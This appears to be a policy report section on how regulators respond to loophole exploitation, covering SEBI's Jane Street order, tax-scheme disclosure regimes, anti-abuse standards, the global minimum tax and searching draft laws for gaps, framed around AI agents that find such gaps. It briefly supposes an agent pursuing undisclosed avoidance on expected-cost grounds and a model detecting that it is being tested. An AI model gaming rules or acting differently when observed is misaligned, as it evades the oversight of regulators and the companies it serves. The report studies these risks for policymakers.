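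Jane Street deposited the money on 14 July, according to TradingHub's *An Analysis of SEBI’s Jane Street Order (Part 1)*. The ban was designed to end on payment. SEBI confirmed this on 21 July in a statement that NSE passed on to brokers in *SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The companies still had to avoid the alleged patterns, and exchanges had to keep watching them.

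In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, alleging that SEBI was biased and had withheld crucial documents (Tiwari, *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*). It wanted records of earlier inquiries, including NSE's November 2024 examination. The firm argued that those inquiries had cleared it (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI replied that it had supplied NSE's report and about 10 gigabytes of trading data, and that its order rested on a much broader investigation (Outlook Business, *Sebi vs Jane Street*).

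The tribunal told SEBI to pause its hearings with the firm, which delayed any final order, according to Asianet Newsable. A year later the two sides were still arguing about documents. Jane Street wanted complete order logs, including who had traded with it. SEBI called the request "absurd" (VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026)) and said the other traders' names were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion with them. But the full logs could matter to the defence, since they would help show whether Jane Street or other traders moved the index.

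On 21 October 2026 the tribunal finished hearing arguments and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. The decision will settle only which records Jane Street gets, so a final finding on manipulation could still be far off.

### Twenty-two months

SEBI began looking into Jane Street's trading in April 2024 because of a lawsuit in New York. Jane Street had accused two of its former traders and the investment firm Millennium of using its secret trading strategy, and a hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. SEBI's staff read about this in the press. In July they asked NSE to examine Jane Street's trades, and in August they questioned the firm. In December they set up a special team, which concluded in February 2025 that the trading appeared to break the law.

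| Period | What SEBI was doing | Alleged days | Options profit on those days (crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to March 2024 | Nothing yet | 11 | 2,866 |
| April to July 2024 | First analysis | 7 | 1,607 |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | Questions, investigation and warning | 0 | 0 |
| May and June 2025 | Watching after the warning | 3 | 370 |

SEBI issued its order 22 months after 31 August 2023, the first day covered by its allegations. It took about seven months to notice the trading, another ten to reach a preliminary view and five more to act. The nine-month break may mean that the questions deterred Jane Street, or only that SEBI had not examined the firm's less profitable days.

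The first section defines the response lag as ending only when a rule closes the gap. The order did not change the rule that lets an Indian company make share trades forbidden to a foreign fund in the same group. So the lag for that gap, measured from the first alleged day, had reached 22 months at the time of the order and was still growing. SEBI may reasonably want to keep the rule, since many Indian companies with foreign owners have honest reasons to trade shares within a day.

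The delay came mainly from deciding to examine the accounts together and working out what the combined trades meant, rather than from slow access to foreign records. All the disputed trades took place on Indian exchanges, which had a record of each one. SEBI first identified the group's companies in India by the "janestreet.com" email addresses on their account forms, then confirmed the link using published accounts and a US broker register.

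### Changes to index options

SEBI had other reasons to worry about expiry-day trading, including its finding that 93% of individual traders in futures and options lost money over three years. On 1 October 2024 it announced several restrictions, one of which limited each exchange to weekly options on a single index. NSE kept the Nifty 50 and ended weekly Bank Nifty options that November. This ended the weekly expiries on which most of the alleged manipulation took place, but the alleged manipulation on three days in May 2025 involved weekly Nifty 50 options.

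In May 2025, before the order, SEBI also changed how exchanges measure options positions, from counting open contracts to measuring exposure to the index. Counting contracts treats all options alike, although some hardly react to the index and others move almost one for one with it. In its warning letter, NSE had noted that Jane Street's position looked small by number of contracts but was abnormally large by exposure to the index.

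In September 2025, after the order, SEBI added limits on index options positions during the trading day. Earlier limits applied at the close, when a trader might already have shed much of a position. On 17 January 2024, Jane Street's exposure through expiring options peaked at ₹46,621 crore just before 2 p.m. and had fallen to ₹24,885 crore by the end of trading. An exchange can enforce a size limit without proving a trader's purpose, but the limit works poorly if each company in a group gets its own allowance.

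In September 2026 SEBI made similar allegations outside index options, accusing two related companies of distorting prices with futures trades and profiting through options on smaller, less actively traded shares (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). SEBI's investigation of Jane Street was due to cover more expiry days and other indices, including the BSE Sensex (Informist).

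### What foreign regulators could add

Jane Street's companies also answer to regulators in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. For international banks, one supervisor usually oversees the whole group's accounts and shares information with supervisors in other countries. A similar arrangement for trading firms could show each regulator which companies belong to the same group, how much risk they carry in total and where their profits go.

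Supervision of this kind might still not have exposed the Indian trades, because its main purpose is to detect losses that could bring down the group, and Jane Street was making $4.3 billion in India. A supervisor in New York or London would have seen a problem in those profits only if they knew India's rules on same-day share trading and cared about traders in Mumbai.

Securities regulators can also ask one another for evidence. Under an agreement drawn up in 2002 by their international body, IOSCO, a regulator that suspects a breach can request trading and bank records, witness statements and the names of the people behind an account. India, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong have signed it. The most useful evidence in this case would probably be messages among Jane Street's traders about why they bought the shares. SEBI says senior staff abroad oversaw the Indian trading,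 so much of this evidence may be outside India.

However, the agreement works only on request. A regulator must first suspect something, then explain what it is looking for and wait for an answer. The agreement does not let it monitor trading abroad continuously or apply its own rules there.

### A local subsidiary for the payments agent

The payments agent could copy the structure of Jane Street's Indian business. Suppose country A bars foreign payments companies from holding its shops' money overnight but lets local companies do so. The agent forms a small company in A to hold the money, while the companies in B and C do everything else. Each company follows the rules for its own type, and A's officials see only a local firm that looks harmless.

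A could again treat the whole group as one company, as SEBI did with Jane Street's four companies. It could also make each company liable for the group's obligations. Joint liability helps only if the group keeps something valuable in A. Jane Street's foreign funds held thousands of crore in Indian government bonds as security for their trades, which SEBI could freeze. A could require the group to keep a deposit there in proportion to its total business with A's shops.

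The sharing agreement would not help A much, because it covers only securities regulators and suspected breaches of securities law. The authorities that license payments companies would need a separate agreement that let them ask about lawful arrangements. A could not rely on a general ban on fraud either, because the payments agent does not deceive anyone or manipulate prices.

SEBI could look up Jane Street's ownership in annual accounts because JSI Investments had existed for years. But an agent can found a company and move contracts to it the next day, long before the company has to publish any accounts. A would therefore need the owners' names in advance, as with the 60-day notice described earlier.

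## Disclosure duties, anti-abuse rules and the global minimum tax

Knowing who owns a company helps officials only if they also know what kind of arrangement to look for. Tax authorities often don't, so they have developed ways to act against schemes they have never seen. They require companies and advisers to report arrangements with suspicious features, and they refuse tax benefits to arrangements that exist mainly to obtain them. Since 2024 many countries have also taxed large companies' profits at a minimum rate of 15%, wherever the companies book them. Some researchers also propose searching every new law for loopholes before it takes effect.

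### Who has to report a scheme

Without a duty to report, a tax authority may not learn of a scheme until it audits an old return. Disclosure rules are meant to shorten that delay.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The scheme resembles one the tax authority has named, produces certain losses or came with suspicious sales terms | A tax advantage is expected to be a main benefit, and the scheme has a "hallmark" | The arrangement crosses a border and has a hallmark; for some hallmarks, tax must also be a main benefit |
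| Who files | The taxpayer and the adviser | Usually the promoter who designed or sold it | Usually the adviser or another intermediary |
| Deadline | With the taxpayer's return | 5 days after the scheme is available or in use | 30 days |

A hallmark is a feature common in avoidance schemes, such as an unusually high fee for the idea. In the United States, the IRS can label a scheme a "listed transaction", which it presumes people use to avoid tax, or a "transaction of interest", which has potential for abuse but carries no such presumption (Tax Controversy 360, *Tax consulting firm permitted to challenge final micro-captive reporting regulations*, 2025).

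The IRS can name a scheme only after discovering it. Other US triggers can catch a new scheme because they depend on how an adviser sold it. For example, a client must file a report if the adviser demanded confidentiality or promised to refund part of the fee if the IRS defeated the scheme. The reporting category that Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed for schemes found with private AI tools similarly depends on how somebody found the scheme, not on what the scheme does.

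US advisers must also keep a list of their clients and give it to the IRS within 20 business days of a request. The IRS can then use one taxpayer's form to identify the adviser, and the adviser's list to find everyone else who bought the scheme. But GAO's *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the IRS could not be sure it received every disclosure and did not check that the forms were complete.

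### What happened to the reports

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, gives each reported scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns. HMRC issued 607 numbers in 2005–06 and only 16 in 2018–19, according to its *Section 7* (2020). The government told parliament that the market for avoidance had shrunk (Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance*). But HMRC's own account of the later years points to under-reporting. In 2014 HMRC gained the power to demand disputed tax up front from users of reportable schemes, which gave promoters a reason not to report. For schemes that paid employees through loans nobody expected them to repay, new reports fell to zero, while the number of users stayed about the same. Promoters had reported only about 113 of roughly 250 such schemes.

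The 2014 law can't explain the whole decline, because the annual total had already fallen to 38 by then. Early reports probably helped HMRC close schemes. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance*, an earlier review by Britain's public auditors, credited disclosure with some important progress but found little evidence that HMRC was stopping the sale of highly contrived schemes. A low number of disclosures can therefore mean that few people are avoiding tax or that few are disclosing it.

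The EU has had the opposite problem. Its 2018 directive, DAC6, had produced more than 53,000 reports by the end of 2023, almost half of them from Germany. The European Court of Auditors' *Combatting harmful tax regimes and corporate tax avoidance* (2024) examined how five countries used the reports. Tax officials had used eight of the 50 reports the auditors followed in further proceedings. The reporting form had no compulsory field for naming the non-EU countries involved, and none of the five countries had yet fined anyone for failing to report. The Netherlands had begun to score reports automatically so that staff could read the riskiest first.

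DAC6 also created a jurisdictional gap. An adviser with branches in several countries could sometimes choose where to report an arrangement, and could pick a country where it was not reportable. The maximum fine also varied, from €20,000 a year in Cyprus to €900,000 in the Netherlands. The European Commission's *evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) found that officials and businesses considered DAC6 the hardest part of the EU's information-sharing rules to apply.

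The European Commission now wants fewer reports. Its *Council Directive on administrative cooperation in the field of taxation (recast)* (2026), proposed in June, would remove the general hallmarks and give advisers 90 days to report, starting from the first binding step, such as signing a contract. The changes would apply from January 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation*. Better reports may be worth waiting for, and complying costs businesses up to €340 million a year. But the general hallmarks are the ones that describe how advisers sell schemes, so they are useful against schemes that officials have not imagined.

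The longer deadline matters less than it seems, because most of the response lag comes after the government receives the report. Suppose a government needs six months to close a gap after learning of it, and an agent then needs one month to find the next. A gap is open 86% of the time if the report arrives after five days, and 90% of the time if it arrives after 90 days.

### Ten years of trying to list one scheme

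Deciding what people must report can take years. A micro-captive is a small insurance company owned by the business it insures. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. The arrangement is lawful if the insurance is real, but the IRS suspects that some of these insurers exist mainly to produce deductions.

The IRS first required reports on microcaptive insurance transactions in a 2016 notice. Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations* recounts how a court struck down the notice in 2022 because the IRS had skipped public consultation and had too little evidence on record. The IRS proposed a new rule in 2023 and finalized it in January 2025. The rule identifies reportable transactions by measurable signs, including the ratio of claims the insurer has paid to premiums it has earned.

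In 2026 a court in Tennessee upheld the new regulations (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Win in Micro-Captive Insurance Case Not End of Legal Road* (2026)). A court in Texas then cancelled the stricter "listed" category but kept the transaction-of-interest category. It held that the IRS had no evidence that most arrangements meeting the "listed" criteria avoided tax (Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026)). Both sides have appealed (Mealey's' *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (2026)).

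The requirement for evidence protects honest businesses from being presumed to avoid tax, but it is hard to meet for a new scheme. An authority that must show what most users are doing before it can act has to wait until the scheme has enough users to study.

### Reports when an agent devises the scheme

Disclosure rules are written for schemes that somebody designs and sells, but an AI agent working inside a company has no outside promoter. Britain covers this case by requiring the user of an in-house scheme to report it (HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*), and US taxpayers must file a disclosure no matter who devised the scheme.

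Britain's hallmarks also don't depend on anyone's state of mind. HMRC explains that they are generally hypothetical tests, such as what an informed observer could reasonably conclude from the arrangement, or whether a promoter could charge a premium fee for it. The observer test would work for an agent's scheme, but the fee test might not, because nobody can charge a premium for such ideas once software can produce them for a few dollars.

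### Broad standards against precise rules

Reporting a scheme to officials does not stop it. An anti-abuse rule lets them refuse the tax benefit because of the scheme's purpose or lack of substance, even if the scheme satisfies every detailed rule.

| Rule | When the authority can refuse the benefit |
|---|---|
| US economic substance doctrine, in statute since 2010 | The transaction does not meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, or the taxpayer has no substantial purpose apart from that tax |
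| EU general anti-abuse rule | A main purpose was a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law, and the arrangement has no valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality |
| Principal purpose test in tax treaties | It is reasonable to conclude that the treaty benefit was one of the principal purposes, unless granting it fits the aim of the treaty |

For example, suppose a foreign investor owns a business in country A, which taxes the dividends at 20%. A's treaty with country B reduces the rate to 5%, so the investor puts a company in B between itself and the business. On annual dividends of $10 million, this saves $1.5 million. If the treaty only requires the company in B to have an office, the investor can rent one for $20,000. Under a principal purpose test, A can examine the investor's reasons for putting the company in B.

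Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, compared the costs of rules and standards in a 1992 article. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore tends to cost more to write and less to apply. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, and a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply to each case. The rule is cheaper overall if more than 100 similar cases arise.

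If AI agents produced 1,000 schemes that had little in common, each precise rule would cover only a few of them, which favours a standard. But applying the standard to all 1,000 would cost $10 million and could occupy the courts for years.

In 1999, the tax scholar David Weisbach added an argument specific to tax. Lawmakers who write a precise rule concentrate on ordinary transactions and accept wrong results in rare ones. Taxpayers then arrange their affairs to get the wrong result, so the rare transaction becomes common. Lawmakers have to add another rule, which has rare cases of its own. If a standard backs up the rules, lawmakers can keep them simple. The argument is stronger when software can search for the rare cases systematically.

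A standard deters little if officials seldom detect the schemes it forbids. In the United States, a taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not disclose the relevant facts. Suppose an undisclosed scheme saves $1 million in tax, and the IRS has a 10% chance of finding and defeating it. If it does, the taxpayer owes the $1 million plus a $400,000 penalty. The expected cost is therefore $140,000, and the taxpayer still gains $860,000 on average. A company that fears bad publicity may hold back anyway, but an agent that only compares expected costs would go ahead.

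### Legal certainty

The main objection to standards is that people should be able to know the law before they act. A broad test gives officials discretion, and a company may give up a sensible investment because it can't tell how an auditor will judge it. Precise rules are also more democratic, since the legislature decides what to tax.

US courts have limited where the economic substance doctrine applies. In the case described earlier, in which retirement accounts owned export companies, the appeals court refused to let the IRS rewrite the transactions because Congress had created both tax breaks. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court held that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply it, which leaves room for ordinary tax choices that Congress meant to allow.

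European judges have been less sympathetic to the objection. In several Danish cases in 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities must refuse the benefits of EU tax directives in cases of abuse, even without a national anti-abuse rule. In its view, a taxpayer who meets the conditions only on paper is not entitled to the benefit. In July 2024 the court rejected a Belgian challenge to DAC6, holding that the directive's terms were broad but clear enough. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that countries interpret those terms differently, so a company could be unsure whether to file even though the terms meet the legal standard of certainty.

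### Purpose when no person chose the structure

All these standards refer to purpose, so they are hard to apply when an agent has compared thousands of structures and nobody at the company can say why it picked one. The result then depends partly on which party is disadvantaged by the missing explanation.

Under the US doctrine, the transaction fails unless the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A company that can't name one is likely to lose. Under the principal purpose test, the authority needs a reasonable basis for concluding that the treaty benefit was a principal purpose, so the company's silence alone helps the authority less. But the OECD, which publishes the model treaty, says in its commentary that the authority should analyse the facts objectively and doesn't need conclusive proof of anyone's intent. It may be enough to show that a company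 in B has no staff and does nothing but pass on dividends.

The instructions people gave the agent are also evidence of purpose. "Reduce our tax" is clearer evidence of a tax purpose than "raise profit after tax". The agent's own explanation deserves less weight, because companies already pay advisers to write up a commercial reason for a structure, and AI would make such documents cheap enough to attach to every filing.

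Officials could also rerun an agent's decision under different conditions, which they can't do with a person's. National officials told the European Court of Auditors that they needed to know whether the main benefit test calls for comparing an arrangement with and without the tax rule behind the advantage. With an agent, they could make that comparison. If the agent chose the company in B in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 4 of 100 when the treaty rate was the same as the ordinary rate, it would be hard to argue that B's skilled workforce was the reason.

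The test would need the same model version, instructions and data, so the company would have to keep them. The result could be misleading if the model detected that it was being tested. Still, the test would give a court useful evidence of the reason for the choice.

### A minimum tax of 15%

The global minimum tax applies regardless of a company's purpose in arranging its affairs. It covers multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profit in a country, a top-up tax makes up the difference. The low-tax country can collect the top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

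Suppose a group moves €100 million of yearly profit from a country that taxes it at 25% to one that taxes it at 5%. The top-up due under the global minimum tax depends on the group's payroll and physical assets in the low-tax country, because the group may exclude profit equal to 5% of each (the percentages are higher until 2033).

| | Local tax | Top-up tax | Saving compared with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
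| No minimum tax | €5 million | €0 | €20 million |
| Minimum tax, no staff or assets | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Minimum tax, €100 million of payroll and assets | €5 million | €9.5 million | €10.5 million |

In this example, the minimum tax halves the gain from moving profit but doesn't slow the search for low-tax structures. Suppose a scheme costs €1 million to devise and run. If moving profit saves 20 points of tax, the group must move €5 million to break even. The minimum tax raises that to €10 million. But if an agent cuts the scheme's cost to €50,000, the group needs to move only €500,000 despite the minimum tax, so the lower cost would far outweigh the effect of the tax. Groups below the revenue threshold don't pay the top-up at all.

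The European Commission expects the global minimum tax to "neutralise aggressive tax planning", and wants to exempt groups subject to it from DAC6 reporting unless a benefit lets a group member pay less than 15%. That expectation seems too optimistic while many countries tax profits at well over 15%.

The calculation also gives companies and governments new details to exploit. If a country cuts a group's tax from €15 million to €10 million on €100 million of profit, the group owes a top-up of about €5 million. If the country instead collects €15 million and pays €5 million back as a qualifying refundable credit, the rules count the credit as income. The group's tax is then €15 million on €105 million of income, or 14.3%, and the top-up falls to €0.75 million. An agent could compare such credits across countries as easily as it compares tax rates.

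Evidence on the effects of the global minimum tax is only starting to arrive. EU tax authorities were due to begin exchanging the first returns, for 2024, on 1 December 2026. In January 2024, the OECD forecast that the tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, but that was before governments changed how it applies to American companies.

### The 2026 arrangement for US companies

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits and objected to other countries also taxing its companies. In January 2026 the countries behind the global minimum tax agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempts groups with a US parent from the top-ups charged by parent countries and other countries. A low-tax country can still charge these groups its own domestic top-up.

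The difference matters because the US tax pools profits from all foreign countries, while the global minimum applies to each country separately. Under the US tax, what a group pays in a high-tax country can therefore offset low tax elsewhere. If a tax haven has no domestic top-up tax, a US group may pay less than 15% there without owing the rest to anyone, whereas a European group with the same subsidiary would normally owe it. This gives groups a reason to prefer a US parent, although moving a parent company can be expensive.

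The US arrangement also complicates the Commission's plan to reduce reporting. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) highlights how the arrangement interacts with the proposed DAC6 exemption. If the exemption covered groups that can still pay less than 15%, tax authorities would lose reports where the minimum tax is weakest.

### Searching a draft law for loopholes

The export-company case shows why a government might want to search a bill for loopholes before enacting it. Congress created the export companies more than two decades before it created the tax-free retirement accounts in 1997. According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, a search of the 1997 draft could have revealed the combination, and a sentence barring the accounts from owning export companies would have prevented it.

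Judges could use the same kind of search. In *Peracchi* (1998), a US appeals court ended its judgment by checking whether it had accidentally approved a tax shelter. The check took two paragraphs and covered only a few possibilities. Software could compare a draft judgment with the rest of tax law, and the judge could narrow the wording if the software found a problem.

Academic researchers ran the searches in Shelter Check, SocioHack and the study of German law. A government that wanted to do the same would need several things:

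- the draft and all related laws in a form that software can read, including foreign laws if the scheme could cross a border;
- a list of what companies can do, like the one in SocioHack;
- experts to reject false alarms;
- time to change the draft and search again.

The search is most useful when it finds new loopholes, but these would also be the hardest for experts to confirm. In SocioHack, after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's strategies for historical rules matched no known amendment (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*). Some of these may be new loopholes and others mistakes, and there is no answer key to tell them apart.

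The same results could help tax avoiders. If a search finds 40 loopholes and parliament closes 30, the other ten would be useful to any tax adviser who obtains the list. Software companies face a similar problem, so researchers usually tell them about a flaw before publishing it. But tax law takes much longer to fix than software, so a tax authority might have to keep its list secret for years, despite pressure from lobbyists and public-records requests to disclose it.

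Secrecy has a drawback too, since outside experts can't correct findings they haven't seen. A lobbyist could also use the search to find an innocent-looking amendment that creates a loophole for one client. But not searching would protect the public only if nobody else searched, and advisers can examine a bill as soon as parliament publishes it. If legislators rewrite the bill the night before the vote, the government loses its head start.

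### The four measures and the payments agent

The payments agent avoids a licence rather than a tax, but country A could adapt all four measures.

| Measure | What A could do alone | What it would need from B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Make its licensed company report any structure that removes a licence requirement while the service stays the same | Reports about companies with no licensed relative in A |
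| Anti-abuse standard | Require a licence whenever avoiding one was a main purpose of the structure | Help with evidence and with collecting fines abroad |
| Minimum standard | Count money held by foreign subsidiaries when it sets the parent's capital | The same minimum, if the parent leaves A |
| Search of draft rules | Test its own drafts against B's and C's published laws | Early sight of their drafts |

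An anti-abuse standard would work well against this agent because the company told it to lower regulatory cost. That instruction is good evidence of purpose, even though every filing was truthful. But a careful company would soon write vaguer instructions, and A would then have to rely on what the structure does, or rerun the agent's decision without B's exemption to see whether it changes.

Before A extends its licence rule to foreign firms, it would help to search the draft for gaps. The search might show that two subsidiaries could each stay below the new threshold, and A could then count their business together from the start. A would not need anyone's permission, but it would have to search again if B changed its own definition a month later.

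A minimum standard depends most on agreement between countries. Suppose the company holds an average of $200 million for shops, A requires capital of 2% of that amount, and each dollar of capital costs it ten cents a year. Moving to B, which requires no capital, saves $400,000 a year. If all three countries required at least 1.5%, the saving would fall to $100,000 a year, and many of the agent's possible structures would no longer be worth their running costs.

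The minimum tax also suggests what A can do if B refuses to join. If A counts the money in B when it sets the parent's capital, the group must hold the full $4 million and gains nothing by moving the shops' contracts. This works as long as the parent is in A. If the agent proposes moving the parent to C, either C must apply the same rule or A must make the capital requirement a condition of serving A's shops.
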